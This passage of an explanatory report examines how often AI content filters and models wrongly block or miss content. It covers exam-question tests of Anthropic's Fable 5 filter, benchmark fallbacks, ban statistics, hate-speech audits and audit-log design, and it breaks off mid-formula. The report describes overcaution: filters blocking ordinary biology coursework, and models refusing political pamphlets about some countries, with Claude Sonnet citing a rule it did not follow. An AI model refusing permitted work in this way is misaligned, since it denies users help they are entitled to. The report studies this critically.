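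### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model kept strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic expanded the programs through which organizations can apply for Mythos. Vetting reduces false positives for the people most affected by them without raising the threshold for everyone else, but it doesn't help researchers who haven't applied or don't qualify.

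Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would pause general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a bioweapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice and released Fable 5 with very broad filters, because waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Withholding a model is like setting the filter threshold to zero, so that no harmful request gets through but every harmless user loses access. Withholding makes sense if the company thinks that even a very broad filter would miss too much, or would block so much that the release would hardly be useful. To judge when the filters are good enough, outsiders would need recall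 and false-positive rates measured the same way before and after the pause. The evaluators who now have employee-like access at Anthropic could in principle check these rates.

### A test with 120 exam questions

An independent test measured the filter on questions that are almost all plainly harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, sent one at a time through Claude Code. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120. Opus 4.8 answered them all. With 95% Wilson intervals added, the results were:

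| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 36% | 28–45% |

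Blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after intense exercise.

The test is good evidence that the filter was blocking ordinary life-science coursework, since even the lower end of the interval for high-school biology is 80%. The test is undated, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's description of the filter before August. According to the test's write-up, the company can retune the filter at any time.

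The overall figure of 36% is much less useful because it depends on the choice of subjects. A test with only mathematics and philosophy would have given 0%. The total includes virology and computer security, which the tester picked expecting blocks. The tester also took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, so the intervals may be too narrow even for MMLU.

The write-up's main finding is that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology. With samples this small, a gap of 15 to 11 is weak evidence. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 10% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the filter made little distinction between the two.

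The zero result for computer security is consistent with Anthropic's published categories, which list education and certification as benign. The result comes from exam questions, so it doesn't show that the filter was accurate for people doing security work, who send code and instructions.

A block in this test appeared as an error message about the usage policy. When several agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job.

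### How a low average and a near-total block fit together

A service can fall back in under 5% of sessions even if it blocks 15 of 15 biology questions, because few sessions are about biology. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall fallback rate would be about 4%.

If nearly every biology session fell back, biology sessions made up at most about 5% of the total, or the average fallback rate would have been higher.

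Half the questions in the independent test came from the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, and Fable blocked 72% of those. If such questions made up 2% of a service's requests, and the filter blocked them at the same rate and flagged nothing else, it would block only 1.4% of all requests, but a student studying biology would still find the model almost unusable.

### Benchmark scores with and without the fallback

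Professional testers had the same problem on a larger scale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results they obtained before the suspension on June 12. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, but 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures.

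If both scores come from the same run, they show roughly how many questions Fable refused:

- Opus must have answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly in Fable's place, since that is the difference between the scores. Refusals were therefore at least 37.6%.
- Fable itself answered 55.6% correctly, so refusals were at most 44.4%.

That is about two in five questions on an exam. Yet counting refusals as failures lowered the score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a business would hardly have noticed the filter from the index alone.

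Other tests gave very different rates:

| Test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

A chart with the article shows a flag rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. These rates show how much flagging depends on the kind of work, but they come from tests and don't estimate how often the filter would flag a typical customer's work.

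On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the filter diverted to Opus, and 15.8% when Opus took the test by itself. The first two rates cover different tasks, which may not be equally difficult, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much the filter lowered performance. Running the diverted tasks on Mythos 5 would have provided a reliable measure, but outside testers had no access to it.

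Which GPQA score is fairer depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, the fallback was automatic, so a user would have got results close to the 93% score. A developer on the API who hadn't set up a fallback would have got refusals on two questions in five. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

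Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to submit its private questions under that policy, so it did not run its verified evaluation.

### Bans and appeals

Operators also publish figures on account bans, which people easily mistake for error rates. Anthropic (2026) reports these for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2025) has the equivalent for the first half:

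| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Successes as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Successes as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

A false-positive rate would be the number of wrongly banned accounts divided by the number of accounts that followed the rules. The table includes neither number. The 3.3% and 0.12% are shares of appeals and bans, respectively, so at best they can help estimate precision.

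Each percentage is flawed even as a measure of precision. The 3.3% covers only people who appealed. People banned by mistake have more reason to appeal than spammers with many other accounts, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans. But reviewers may also reject some valid appeals, which would lower the figure.

In the 0.12% figure, every ban without a successful appeal counts as correct, including about 1.4 million that nobody appealed. Some users who didn't appeal may not have known they could, or may have opened an account with a competitor instead. If reviewers overturned only mistaken bans, at least 0.12% of bans were wrongful.

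If users wrongly banned by Anthropic had a 20% chance of appealing and winning, there were about 8,500 wrongful bans in the second half of 2025, or 0.6% of all bans. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 47,000. Anthropic could estimate the actual number by reviewing a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

The figures also cover much more than content filtering. For instance, Anthropic can ban an account for using Claude from an unsupported country, regardless of what the user typed. An appeal filed near the end of one half-year may succeed in the next, so the successes counted in one half-year may include appeals filed in the previous one.

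Reports of child sexual abuse material have a similar problem. Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first period, the company described matching uploads against hashes of known material, and for the second it also mentioned detection classifiers. The increase might come from better detection, more users, or more of the material per user. The counts don't distinguish between these causes or measure how much material the filters missed.

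### Rare conversations on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users), or suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

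These are base-rate estimates, which operators rarely publish. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The two figures for suicide differ in definition as well as in unit. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI called the analysis initial and cautioned that for events this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. Correcting for labeling mistakes, for example, can change the estimate tenfold depending on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose the detector recognizes 90% of the real cases and the measured rate is 0.15%. If it also wrongly marks 0.05% of other users, the true rate is about 0.11%. If it wrongly marks 0.14%, which would be an excellent error rate for almost any other purpose, the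 true rate is about 0.01%.

OpenAI also had clinicians rate its model's answers in such conversations, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These ratings don't measure how accurately OpenAI detects the conversations, but the disagreement limits how well anyone can measure a filter for harmful answers. If the judgment is yes or no, and clinicians make mistakes independently and at the same rate, this level of agreement means that each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. Even a perfect filter would then appear to be wrong on at least 13% of answers if a single clinician supplied the labels. A majority vote among several clinicians would help, unless they disagree because there is no clear right answer.

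### Guessing who is under 18

ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, determines how strict the other filters are. It uses signals such as the account's age, the user's usual hours of activity, and their stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for under-18s. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct this by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

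A false positive here is an adult treated as a minor, and a false negative is a minor treated as an adult. OpenAI's announcement of the rollout included no rate for either. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly restricts 5% of adults. It would then restrict 13.5% of all users, and a third of those restricted would be adults.

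An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager faces stricter rules in every conversation until they prove their age, whereas an ordinary false flag on one message may not recur on the next. The number of adults who prove their age would be a minimum for the number of wrongful restrictions, just as the number of successful appeals is a minimum for wrongful bans, because some people would rather accept the restrictions than send in a selfie.

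## What outside audits found about wrongly blocked and missed content

Outside researchers usually audit a filter by sending it texts already labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, then counting its mistakes. Most of these audits concern hate speech, because researchers have large labeled collections of it and several companies let anyone use their moderation filters.

### How to test a filter from outside

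The overall error rates from such a test reveal little about a running service, because the texts are often harder than ordinary traffic. Comparing error rates between groups is more informative. If a filter flags 5% of all harmless posts but 15% of harmless posts about Muslims, then

suppression ratio = group's false-positive rate / overall false-positive rate = 15% / 5% = 3

The ratio puts strict and lenient filters on the same scale, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would also give a ratio of 3.

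Posts about one group may also be harder to classify than posts about another. To rule that out, the auditor can change one word in a sentence, for example turning "My neighbor is Christian" into "My neighbor is Muslim", and compare the two scores. The rest of the sentence has to mean the same thing after the swap, so the test sentences tend to be short and artificial.

Some filters give different answers to the same text, so careful auditors send each text several times. Averaging the results gives a better estimate of how often users get blocked than taking a majority vote, which shows the filter's usual verdict. For example, if a filter flags a harmless message 20% of the time and the auditor takes a majority vote over five runs, there is only about a 6% chance that the message will count as flagged.

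Mahomed and colleagues published an early audit of this kind in 2024, using repeated runs. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Mahomed's team had GPT write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular US television shows and checked which synopses OpenAI's moderation system flagged. The system flagged a substantial portion, more often in some genres than in others. OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the filter, so the audit matters now mainly for its method, which later researchers borrowed.

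### Separating the filter from the model

If a chatbot's model is publicly available to download, an auditor can distinguish blocks by the operator's filter from the model's own refusals. The auditor runs the model locally without a filter, sends the same prompts to both the local model and the hosted service, and compares the results.

If the local model refuses 20% of the prompts and the hosted service declines 35%, the service has added 15 percentage points. The filter itself could be flagging anywhere from 15% to 35% of the prompts, because it may also catch requests the model would have refused anyway. Some of the 15 points may instead come from extra instructions the operator gave the hosted model, or from a slightly different model version, so the auditor needs to match the version, settings and instructions as closely as possible.

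Lipphardt (2026) found that web interfaces consistently apply more restrictive moderation, and the result held across several automated judges. This is consistent with operators adding restrictions around their models, but either a separate filter or hidden instructions could produce the pattern.

Audit results also depend on the tester's language and location. Gosain (2026) analyzed over 700,000 replies from 15 language models to sensitive questions sent from 12 locations in 13 languages. In German contexts, 14.3% of replies were evasive, compared with 24.9% in Zulu contexts. An auditor who tests only in English from one country could easily miss such differences.

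Outsiders cannot run a closed model locally, but some cloud providers let customers turn the filters off, so any remaining refusals come from the model itself. The largest recent study of political requests used this approach.

### Hate speech and the words that trigger a flag

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using over five million queries. They drew on four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes without slurs, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts flagged and the second is the percentage of hateful texts missed:

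| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
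| Perspective API (Google) | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half the texts were hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates, which gives 80.6%. The reported accuracy is 70.3%, which fits a miss rate of about 54%.

The filters' errors were mostly harmless posts flagged in HateXplain, where slurs and group names are common, and hateful posts missed in ToxiGen, where such words are rarer. This suggests that the filters were reacting to particular words. To check, Hartmann and colleagues hid words one at a time and measured how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" made OpenAI's filter more likely to wrongly flag a text, while "lucky" and "health" made it more likely to miss hateful texts.

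Swapping words gave a similar result. Replacing the majority group's term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's filter showed the least bias of the five in this test. The filters' training data is a likely cause. In the HateXplain dataset, for example, 85% of the sentences containing one of the test's neutral identity terms were labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on similar data could score quite well by treating the term itself as a sign of hate speech.

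The most extreme result was for Google's service on ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. The set had 200 hateful texts and 200 harmless ones, and the service flagged 385 in total, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Some of the errors come from thresholds that an operator could change. Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

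Some of the apparent errors also come from incorrect labels. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 928 apparent false positives and 1,086 apparent misses. Depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the codes they assigned to the false positives meant the text was hateful after all, and another 9% to 17% meant they couldn't decide. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows, but not by enough to explain the larger gaps. The results also predate omni-moderation, OpenAI's current filter.

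### Plot summaries and identity groups

Filters on generative services can block a story before its author sees it, whereas social media filters judge posts that people have already written. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whether filters on generative services wrongly flag text about some groups more than others. They tested Perspective API, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt.

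The audit used 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. Because hand-labeling the summaries would have been expensive, the auditors used age ratings and counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated PG-13 or milder, or the television equivalent. This method can only measure false positives, because an R-rated film may have an innocent summary.

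Three of the filters return a yes-or-no flag, which gives these false-positive rates:

| Filter | Short texts | Longer texts | Group with the highest ratio on longer texts | That group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 20% | 3% | Men (5.05) | About 15% |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 6% | Non-Christian religions (2.35) | About 14% |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 60% | 8% | Men (2.96) | 25% |

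Many of the flagged summaries were violent, which may help explain the high rates for men, a surprising result in a study about marginalized groups. In a sample of 50 false positives from OpenAI's filter on the longer texts, 29 involved violence and 25 involved sexual content. A PG-13 rating means that teenagers may watch a shooting in a film, but a summary of the shooting can still fall within a filter's "violence" category. Many of these flags may therefore be correct under the provider's policy, even if they are a nuisance to a screenwriter.

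Religion is a clearer case. After controlling for text length, type of dataset and the other groups, Proebsting and colleagues found that text about non-Christian religions had about 3.1 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI's filter, 3.8 times by Claude and 5.4 times by Llama Guard. They found a similar bias in the services that return scores. But OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard were slightly less likely to wrongly flag text about disability than comparable text that didn't mention it.

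Filters often flagged text about a group under a category that matched a stereotype of that group. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. An overall error rate would not show this pattern, but the category scores that some filters return do.

OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training its filter on synthetic sentences such as "[subject] is selfish". On a test set made from similar templates, the filter's suppression ratio was zero for most groups, but 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for "straight" and similar words. The extra training data apparently worked for the other groups but not for sexual orientation.

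Proebsting and colleagues sent each text only once to save money. Random variation largely averages out of the overall rates because there were so many texts, but finding which texts get inconsistent answers would require sending each one more than once.

Providers could classify the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on artificial sentences that combine "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems were more consistent for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than for groups defined by education, interests and class. Mistral's moderation endpoint was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech.

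### When the same word can be friendly or hateful

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves with affection or pride, which linguists call reclamation. Reclaimed slurs are hard to filter correctly because the same sentence may be friendly from one author and hateful from another, and the filter usually has no information about who wrote it.

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs used against Black people, gay people and women. They asked 21 members of those communities whether a filter should report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

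They compared the share of people who would report a post with its "identity attack" score from Perspective API. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when the post's author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 otherwise, so the scores were much closer to how people judged an outsider's use of the word. No post with that slur scored below 0.40. For the slur against women, the gaps were similar, at 0.18 and 0.22. These comparisons treat the score as a probability, which it may not be, but that wouldn't explain why the assumed author matters much more for one slur than for the other.

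The filter also missed ordinary meanings. One post with a high score was about smoking 20 cigarettes, using the British slang word.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same posts to test newer systems, including OpenAI's omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. WildGuard flagged every post that the community members had mostly judged to be reclaimed, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, so standalone posts are an unusual input, but a filter that flags almost any text containing a slur would be useless for telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones.

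Omni-moderation gave high scores for hate or harassment to many posts that used reclaimed slurs, and scores near zero to some derogatory posts, especially those with the slur against women. *Policy Over Purpose* also describes written explanations from omni-moderation, which normally returns only scores, so the paper's other results for that system are hard to interpret.

Chance and Chang also added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is allowed. The average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognizing reclaimed posts rose from 45% to 64%, but the filter also became more likely to miss real abuse. Raising the threshold alone could have produced much of the improvement.

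They conclude that all the systems do worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The systems agreed least with the majority of annotators on the slur against Black people, often less than chance would produce. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the annotators barely agreed with one another on whether posts used that slur in a reclaimed way, and even a perfect filter would appear to fail if the labels were close to random. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was −0.03 for that slur, compared with 0.10 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women. The systems' agreement with the annotators followed the same order.

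The annotators came from professional networks in AI, and the researchers selected posts that another classifier rated as either very toxic or not toxic at all, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary posts. WildGuard's result is still informative because no plausible change to the labels would make WildGuard accurate.

### Counseling sessions

A filter on a mental health chatbot could do harm by stopping a client from talking about suicide or by letting through a reply that makes things worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 transcripts of human-led counseling through three filters. An earlier research team had rated 154 of the transcripts as high-quality counseling and 104 as low-quality.

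OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, so neither would have interrupted much therapy. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that includes medical and financial advice. Without that category, it would have flagged about 3%. An operator of a counseling service would presumably turn the category off, since giving advice is part of counseling.

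The filters did badly at detecting toxic or inappropriate replies by the counselor. Kim and colleagues report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a filter correctly passes. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The false-positive rate follows from the two numbers:

false-positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

| Filter | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Implied false-positive rate |
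|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-moderation | 9% | 53% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 51% | 33% |
| Mistral model trained by Kim and colleagues | 51% | 58% | 35% |

Llama Guard 3 had much higher recall than the other two ready-made filters, but it flagged harmless replies almost as often as harmful ones, so it did little better than guessing. The researchers' own model caught about half the harmful replies and flagged about a third of the harmless ones, which would be far too many for a live service.

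The recall estimates are also uncertain because there may have been only 35 harmful items. Recall values of 0.0286, 0.3429 and 0.5143 match 1/35, 12/35 and 18/35 to four decimal places. If there were 35 items, the 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 51% for Llama Guard's recall and about 3% to 22% for omni-moderation's. The flag rates probably come from a different set of items, because Llama Guard's 28% is lower than both its false-positive rate and its recall, and a filter's overall flag rate on the same items would have to lie between the two.

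OpenAI's categories cover content such as harassment, violence and self-harm. A dismissive reply to a depressed client may fit none of them, so low recall here doesn't mean that the filters missed the content they were designed to catch.

Kim and colleagues ran each filter five times and took a majority vote. Few results varied between runs, so the vote probably made little difference.

### Requests to criticize governments

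In July 2026 the Associated Press reported in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* that Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. The story covered a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured refusals by models, not blocks by filters. In March 2026, the Board accessed ten models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds and switched off the clouds' content filters. It didn't use the chatbots' own apps, so the results may differ from what a person using Claude or ChatGPT would have seen.

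The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. For every target, it asked each model five times for a protest flyer and five times for a satirical limerick. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

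Overall, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives both figures for eight of them:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
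| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the report's text. A separate table about Taiwan disagrees with them, apparently because its Gemini and DeepSeek row labels are swapped, as are its two GPT row labels. Exchanging the labels makes the averages match.

An AI classifier decided which answers were refusals. On 390 answers that people had checked, it recognized 97.6% of refusals and wrongly marked 2.7% of the other answers as refusals. Adjusting for these errors with the Rogan–Gladen correction gives refusal rates of about 33% and 12%, so classifier errors can't explain the gap.

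The study's small sample of ten places is a bigger concern, and repeating a prompt five times doesn't enlarge it. The five restrictive places ranked first to fourth and sixth for refusals, with Taiwan fifth. If the laws were unrelated to the refusals, a ranking at least this lopsided in either direction would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a pattern, though the Board didn't choose the places at random.

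The cause is unknown. The models may have learned caution from their training data, or developers may have trained them to be cautious for another reason, such as protecting protesters. A country's laws alone don't seem to explain the refusals, since Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where the laws are permissive.

Other kinds of request showed no such gap. The models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places. They refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

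### Censorship or editorial choice

Critics see wrongful blocks and refusals as a threat to free expression. The Oversight Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model extends one country's speech restrictions to users elsewhere. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) also calls the refusals censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, similarly believes that automated moderation on social media often silences journalists, activists and minorities.

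Several filters flag harmless text more often when it mentions certain religions or gay people, and several models are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Board's study contains no evidence that any government ordered these refusals, and the Board stresses that it can't tell deliberate restrictions from side effects of training.

The filter audits also measure which posts are flagged, not which are removed. When OpenAI's moderation endpoint flags a post, the app's developer decides whether to delete it, send it to a person for review or do nothing, and the auditors couldn't observe those decisions.

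Some of the critics' figures also need careful reading. The EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This is much more likely to mean that 77% of the Arabic posts Meta deleted as terrorist content were nonviolent than that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would have removed most Arabic content from its platforms. On that reading, the systems' precision was 23%, which is bad for the people affected, but the figure doesn't measure what share of all nonviolent Arabic posts was wrongly deleted.

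Filters also raise a philosophical question about whose speech they block. A user who asks for a flyer and then hands it out is plainly trying to express something. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, considers whether people's AI-generated posts should be treated the same as posts they made without AI. It also discusses Fisher's opposing view that text a user generates through a language model is not the user's own speech. If Fisher is right, a refusal resembles a ghostwriter turning down a job. Even then, the user loses access to information and help, which the Oversight Board counts as part of freedom of expression.

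Providers can answer that they are entitled to decide what their products write. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be politically even-handed, while xAI aims to "maximize" user control. The Board's results on opinions fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.1 often declined to take sides, Grok 4 Fast almost never declined, and most models treated the two groups of places about the same.

Claude Sonnet refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target political leaders "regardless of country", but it made all five of the flyers requested about Trump and all five about King Charles. A company could defend a rule against attacking any leader, or one that protects people in dangerous places, but it would be harder to defend a stated rule that its model doesn't follow.

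The other defense is that some over-blocking is worth it to prevent severe harm. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to err on the side of caution, since generative AI has contributed to real injuries and deaths. Weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrongful block supports this for weapons, and Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5. But the argument is weaker for much of what these audits tested. In a sample of 50 short texts that OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged, 42 were about politics, where a miss usually does far less harm.

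More false positives don't always mean fewer misses, either. On Civil Comments, Microsoft's filter made both kinds of error about three times as often as Amazon's. A company using Microsoft's filter could reduce both by switching to Amazon's, at least on similar texts. Reducing misses requires more false positives only when a filter is already about as accurate as it can be.

### Notice and appeal

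The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. It also wants them to publish how they respond to government requests. Meta adopted a similar practice in 2024, when it followed the Board's recommendation to tell users if it removed a post because of a government request.

Giving an accurate reason for a block would be straightforward when a filter enforces a known rule, because the operator can record which rule the filter applied. It is much harder when the model learned to refuse in training. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king when it refused to write a flyer, but a model's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence of the cause. If the developer doesn't know why the model refused, it can't give an accurate reason, but it could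 still say whether a filter or the model declined the request, which would help users and auditors.

The EFF recommends that companies regularly audit their systems for bias and have people, not software, decide appeals promptly. Its proposals are about social media, where a wrongly deleted post can be restored. Someone whose chatbot request is blocked usually wants the answer immediately and may rephrase the question or try another service. An appeal would matter more to a user who keeps getting blocked, such as a biologist or a novelist writing about a war.

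Human reviewers wouldn't settle every case. The annotators of reclaimed slurs came from the communities concerned and still disagreed about most posts, so the outcome of an appeal might depend on who read it. The EFF also recommends letting users provide context, and the slur study suggests this could help. For two of the three slurs, annotators were less likely to want a post reported when they assumed that its author belonged to the group. A user who appeals can supply that information, though the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

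## How records are kept and what court cases have shown

A reviewer who hears an appeal months after a block has to rely on what the operator saved. Besides the text of the exchange, the reviewer often needs to know what the filter did with it, which rules applied, and whether a person looked at it.

### What a log entry needs

Suppose the graduate student with the dying virus culture appeals a block. To reconstruct the decision from an audit log, the reviewer would need these fields:

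| Field | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time, and an account or session identifier | Which rules applied that day? Was the request part of a longer pattern? |
| Model version | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Filter version | Did the filter change, or did the traffic? |
| Policy version | Did the rules prohibit the request when the student sent it? |
| Input and output, or their hashes | Was the flag correct? (A hash can only confirm that a copy is genuine.) |
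| Score | Was it a close call? |
| Threshold | Why did this score count as a flag? |
| Action | Did the student get a block, a fallback answer, a warning or nothing? |
| Reviewer and decision | Did a person see the flag, and what did they conclude? |

Some of these fields are useless alone. For example, a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different versions of a classifier.

The log also has to distinguish a real score of zero from a zero returned because a check never ran. Otherwise an auditor will count unexamined content as clean. For example, OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns zeros for images in its text-only categories.

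Operators can protect privacy by storing hashes of chats instead of the text. If a user later produces a copy of a flagged chat, the auditor hashes the copy and compares the result with the log. A match shows that the copy is genuine, but only an exact copy will match. If no copy survives, the auditor can't judge whether the flag was right.

Short texts need extra protection when they are hashed, because someone who suspects that a user typed one of a thousand likely questions can hash all thousand and look for a match. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number, called a salt, to each text before hashing it, and keep the salts secret.

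### Making changes to a log visible

An operator controls its own log, so it could edit an embarrassing entry after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let H(a, b) be the hash of a followed by b, and let e₁ to e₄ be four log entries.

1. The operator hashes the first entry: h₁ = H(e₁).
2. It hashes the second entry together with the previous hash: h₂ = H(h₁, e₂).
3. It does the same for the others: h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) and h₄ = H(h₃, e₄).
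4. It gives h₄ to someone outside the company.

If the operator later changes a score in e₂ from 0.91 to 0.19, h₂ changes, which changes h₃ and h₄. When the outsider recomputes the chain, the result no longer matches the saved h₄. But if nobody outside has a copy of h₄, the operator can edit the entry and recompute the hashes from h₂ onward, and the chain will still look consistent.

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow, because the outsider has to recompute every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

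L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃), L₄ = H(e₄)

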